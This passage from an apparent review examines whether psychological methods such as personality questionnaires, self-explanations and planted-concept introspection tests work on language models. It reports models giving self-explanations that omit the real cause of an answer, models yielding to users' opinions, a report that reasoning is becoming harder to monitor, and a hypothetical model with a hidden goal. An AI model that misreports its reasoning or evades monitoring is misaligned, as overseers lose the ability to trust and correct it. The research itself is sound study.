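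Pafla and colleagues also doubt that such findings help the people who use a system. They imagine a clinic that scores patients by adding points: one for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised blood marker, half a point for being over 65, and minus one if there is clearly another cause. A nurse can see which change would alter the decision. A chatbot can give the same advice with fluent reasons, but staff can't tell what would change its advice. A diagram of the chatbot's features probably wouldn't help them much either. This objection applies to giving nurses the diagrams, not to using them for research.

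Internal experiments can also correct a psychological hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise that line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They couldn't have distinguished planning from improvisation by reading the finished couplet, since both can produce a good rhyme.

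The researchers found such planned words in only about half the poems. Their transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The Dallas graph explains only one answer to one sentence. To claim that the model usually works out the state before naming its capital, researchers would need to repeat the swap with a large sample of cities and wordings, as Taylor and Taylor sampled scenes.

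## Questionnaires and self-explanations

Psychologists also study people by asking about their habits and feelings, or about how they reached a particular decision. Language models can answer both kinds of question, and asking takes far less work than tracing features. But a fluent answer may have little to do with how the model behaves or what happens inside it.

### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

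A personality questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, that people rate on a scale, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Most questionnaires that researchers have given to language models measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A questionnaire has construct validity to the degree that it measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

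Answers to items about the same trait should correlate, so people who agree with "I talk a lot" should usually agree with "I enjoy large parties" too. Psychologists often summarise these correlations with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. Four items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of (4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73, just above the usual minimum of 0.7. Thirty such items give 0.95.

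Good questionnaires also include reversed items, such as "I keep quiet around strangers", which talkative people should reject. To score a reversed item on this scale, the psychologist subtracts the answer from 6. The trait score is the average over all items.

| Item | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| I talk a lot | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| I enjoy large parties | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| I keep quiet around strangers (reversed) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
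| I prefer to spend evenings alone (reversed) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Extraversion score | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Carl strongly agrees with everything, so his score is (5 + 5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3. A moderately outgoing person would get the same score, but Carl's is meaningless. He would look like an extreme extravert if the questionnaire had only the first two items, and like an extreme introvert if it had only the last two.

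Finally, scores should predict behaviour. People who score high on extraversion, for example, should talk more. This is a modest requirement, since broad traits predict any single behaviour only weakly. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correlation in people rarely exceeds 0.20, a level at which the trait accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

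### Personality tests for language models

Early chatbots often would not answer questionnaires. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports that language models refused to answer nearly half the questions on standard human tests.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable results in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five test and a 44-item one. To get varied answers from each model, they put one of 50 short self-descriptions before each item, such as a statement that the speaker likes to remodel homes. With five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale, this made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. If the tests work, a simulated respondent who scores high on a trait in one test should also score high on it in the other.

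| Model | Correlation between tests, before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Instruction training takes a model that has only learned to predict text and teaches it to carry out requests. The two best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, reached 0.90.

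Serapio-García and colleagues also told four models to take on particular personalities and write social media posts. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in studies of people. But the models were given the same personality instructions before both tasks, so the results could match because the models were playing the same character each time. The study is good evidence that these models can maintain an assigned character, but not that they have a personality of their own.

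*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) looked for the human pattern of answers in language models and did not find it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item test without assigning them a character, and compared their answers with those of about a million people. They measured "agree bias" as the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reversed ones. Anna's is 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 and Carl's is 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 per cent of people, which is suggestive but could be chance.

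The three models then took a 60-item test in the role of 100 different characters. People's answers to this test fall into five clusters, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. Alpha was still 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, higher than the 0.87 for people, so a high alpha doesn't guarantee that a test measures the intended traits. These results don't directly contradict those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who mainly tested whether scores agreed with other scores rather than whether the items formed five clusters.

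### Agreeing with everything, or with nothing

Much newer models still tend to agree or disagree with items regardless of content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item test to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. For neuroticism, people who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, a correlation of −0.82. Across the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with ordinary items such as "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with reversed items such as "I keep my cool".

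They calculate the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias as (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is this correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 9 per cent in people and 84 per cent in models. Across all five traits, it is 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out did not change the pattern.

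These shares describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model, so if all the models had nearly the same personality, even a small bias would account for most of the differences. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was about as large as a typical person's.

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 tests, including gambling tasks and questionnaires. The fewer reversed items a test had, the more consistent the models seemed (a correlation of −0.95). Consistency (alpha) was 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with almost no reversed items and about zero on balanced tests. In a gambling task, a reversed item is one where the risky option has the other label. A model that prefers option B whether it is risky or safe looks like a consistent gambler if B is always the risky one. A researcher could therefore give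 a model almost any profile by choosing which items to include.

The cause is unclear. Chatbot training might be expected to make models too agreeable, but some models leaned towards disagreeing.

### Do the scores predict what models do?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks from psychology. In one task, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, and it chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and is then given the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it changes its answer to match the user's.

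About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One large model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, their agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they were no more likely to give in to the user.

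Kocielnik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, suspected that the questionnaire was part of the problem. Broad traits predict behavior poorly in people too. Questions about what someone intends to do in a specific situation predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The researchers wrote such questions for four tasks and tried them on 11 models, varying each model's settings and instructions.

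When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for giving in to users and 0.22 for the card game. The correlations for the Big Five scores were no higher than 0.07 on any of these. On the fourth task, which measures stereotyped associations, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

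The answers to the questions stay in the conversation, though, so they can influence the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the tasks in separate conversations. The answers were still linked to behaviour for honesty and stereotypes, but not for giving in to users. On that task, the models' behaviour wasn't consistent from one conversation to the next, so there was no stable tendency to predict. The second experiment is closer to the situation of a company that questions a chatbot before releasing it, because the chatbot's later conversations with users won't include those questions and answers.

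### Questionnaires built for machines

Questionnaires written for humans may ask chatbots about the wrong things, such as going to parties, which a chatbot can't do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave every item to 25 models 30 times each, and they almost never refused to answer. Their answers formed five stable clusters, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each cluster had an alpha of at least 0.93.

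Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample for the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55, so their unreliability can't explain the low figure. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

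Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Even for this trait, models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote more words than the others. Questions that don't apply to chatbots, such as those about parties, therefore don't fully explain why human questionnaires fail on them.

Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to use one model's ratings to validate another model's self-description.

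Some patients exaggerate or hide their problems, so clinical questionnaires include validity scales, which are sets of items designed to detect this. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapts the idea to language models' reports about their own knowledge. Its six scales fell into two nearly independent groups, one for over-reporting and one for under-reporting, as validity scales do in clinical tests. Researchers could use such scales to decide when to discard a profile, but a model that passes them could still describe itself wrongly.

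*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a field of measurement for AI systems. Each version of a system would get a profile of traits instead of a single ranking. These traits would include how easily users can sway it and how well it tracks where its information came from. Researchers would measure them with varied tests over time, without deciding whether the system is conscious. One trait is calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even if it often writes "I may be wrong".

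This seems a better plan than asking models to describe themselves, because most of these traits can be measured from behaviour. But each proposed trait still has to pass the same checks as human questionnaires. In Contreras's study, the models' ranking on direct statements was unrelated to their ranking on short scenarios about the same tendency, so a plausible trait name doesn't guarantee that there is one thing to measure.

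### How people explain their own choices

People can be wrong about the causes of a choice they made a moment ago. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

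When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising related pairs roughly doubled how often students gave the associated answer, in this case Tide. The students tended to give other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

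Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the process behind a choice, so they give whatever reason seems plausible. As evidence, they noted that people who only heard about such experiments gave much the same reasons as those who had taken part. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that reports are more trustworthy when people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. The shoppers instead had to explain a choice they had already made, and they may never have noticed its cause.

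### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, with the tracing method they used on the Dallas sentence. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method that children learn at school:

- 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
- 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

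Tracing instead showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum from the rough size of the two numbers. The other used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Suppose the first path narrows the sum down to between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95 without any carrying.

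The model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it learned to add from training that rewarded the right answer, whatever the method. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the standard explanation.

The explanation is still a good justification, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, but it is false as a causal account and predicts the wrong mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If the rough estimate is too high, the parallel method gives 105, which forgetting to carry could never produce. A behavioural experiment that recorded many wrong answers might therefore have cast doubt on the model's explanation without examining the model's internals.

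### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum only after giving the answer. Reasoning models write out their steps first, so a line such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can help produce the answer, just as a person's notes on paper can. Visible reasoning is therefore potentially much better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on a line by changing that line. If they change 15 to 14 and the model still answers 95, the answer didn't depend on it.

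The reasoning a model writes out can also omit the real cause of its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong. As with the stockings, an option's position affected the choice, but the reasons given for the choice didn't mention it.

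The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning that researchers could check.

### Planting a state and asking about it

To test whether a model can report its internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a known pattern of activity to a model. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

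A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named that concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so the successes weren't just a general tendency to say yes.

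Most trials failed, some of them oddly. With "ocean" planted, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the pattern for bread in the model's activity just before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its judgement about what it had meant to write therefore depended partly on its earlier activity and not only on the text.

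Other researchers have since repeated the main experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a smaller one, Gemma3-27B.

| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
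| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama are for the best layer and exclude garbled answers. Finding no false alarms in 30 trials also does not rule out a true rate of nearly 10 per cent, which would produce that result about one time in 20.

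### What the models notice

Both open models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. If the models had partial access to the planted concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, so they guess a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people also fill in a plausible answer. On this view, the correct names come from the planted pattern itself, which makes the model more likely to write the word whether or not it has detected anything.

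Their controls also call for caution about the detection, because part of the effect is a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, a planted pattern led Qwen to agree 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it said yes more often when asked about an injection in itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report one in a different model.

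*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma3-27B detects an injection. By default, a group of "gate" features makes the model answer no. Injected patterns activate features in earlier layers that suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the network, in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing and naming.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma3-27B claimed to notice an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The last row of the table shows the results after the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests. They had suspected that chatbots learn to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what the chatbots can detect.

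Wording can have an even larger effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model detected 0.3 per cent of them at first, and 39.9 per cent when given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Signs of detection were present inside the model even when its answer was a denial, but these signs faded in the last layers.

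Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also think the model has some access to what was planted. In their test with nine concepts, the concept the model named gave 1.05 bits of information about which one was planted, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald object that a planted pattern could make its own word more likely without the model recognising anything, so this dispute is still open.

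### Checking self-reports against internal evidence

Researchers can rarely check people's reports in this way. Surgeons sometimes stimulate an awake patient's brain and ask what the patient notices, but only during treatment and at a few places. With an open model, anyone can insert a state, ask the model about it, remove it and ask again, thousands of times. If the model's answer doesn't change when the state does, it isn't a report of that state, even if it happens to be true.

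Such checks can also show how informative a particular answer is. Suppose a model notices 20 per cent of planted states and gives false alarms in 3 per cent of trials without one, which is about the highest false-alarm rate that fits Lindsey's 100 trials. If half of all trials contain a planted state, a "yes" raises the chance that there is one from 50 to 87 per cent, while a "no" lowers it only to 45 per cent. If only one conversation in 100 contains the state, the chance after a "yes" is just 6 per cent. A "yes" may then still help in choosing which conversations to examine, but it isn't enough to conclude that the state is present.

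Self-reports can be most useful as a source of hypotheses, because tracing a mechanism takes a lot of work and researchers may not know what to look for. They could ask a model with a hidden goal whether it has any unusual preferences, look for features that match its answer, and then suppress those features to see whether both the behaviour and the report change. A false answer would waste some of their time but wouldn't mislead them for long, because the experiment doesn't depend on trusting the model.

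A model that passes such a test for one kind of state may still fail for another. It might detect a planted word but wrongly describe how it adds two numbers, and planted states are unlike anything in ordinary use. Reports can also change while the state they describe stays the same, as the Qwen model's did when it was given a document about introspection. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the checks for each new kind of question and whenever a company retrains the model.
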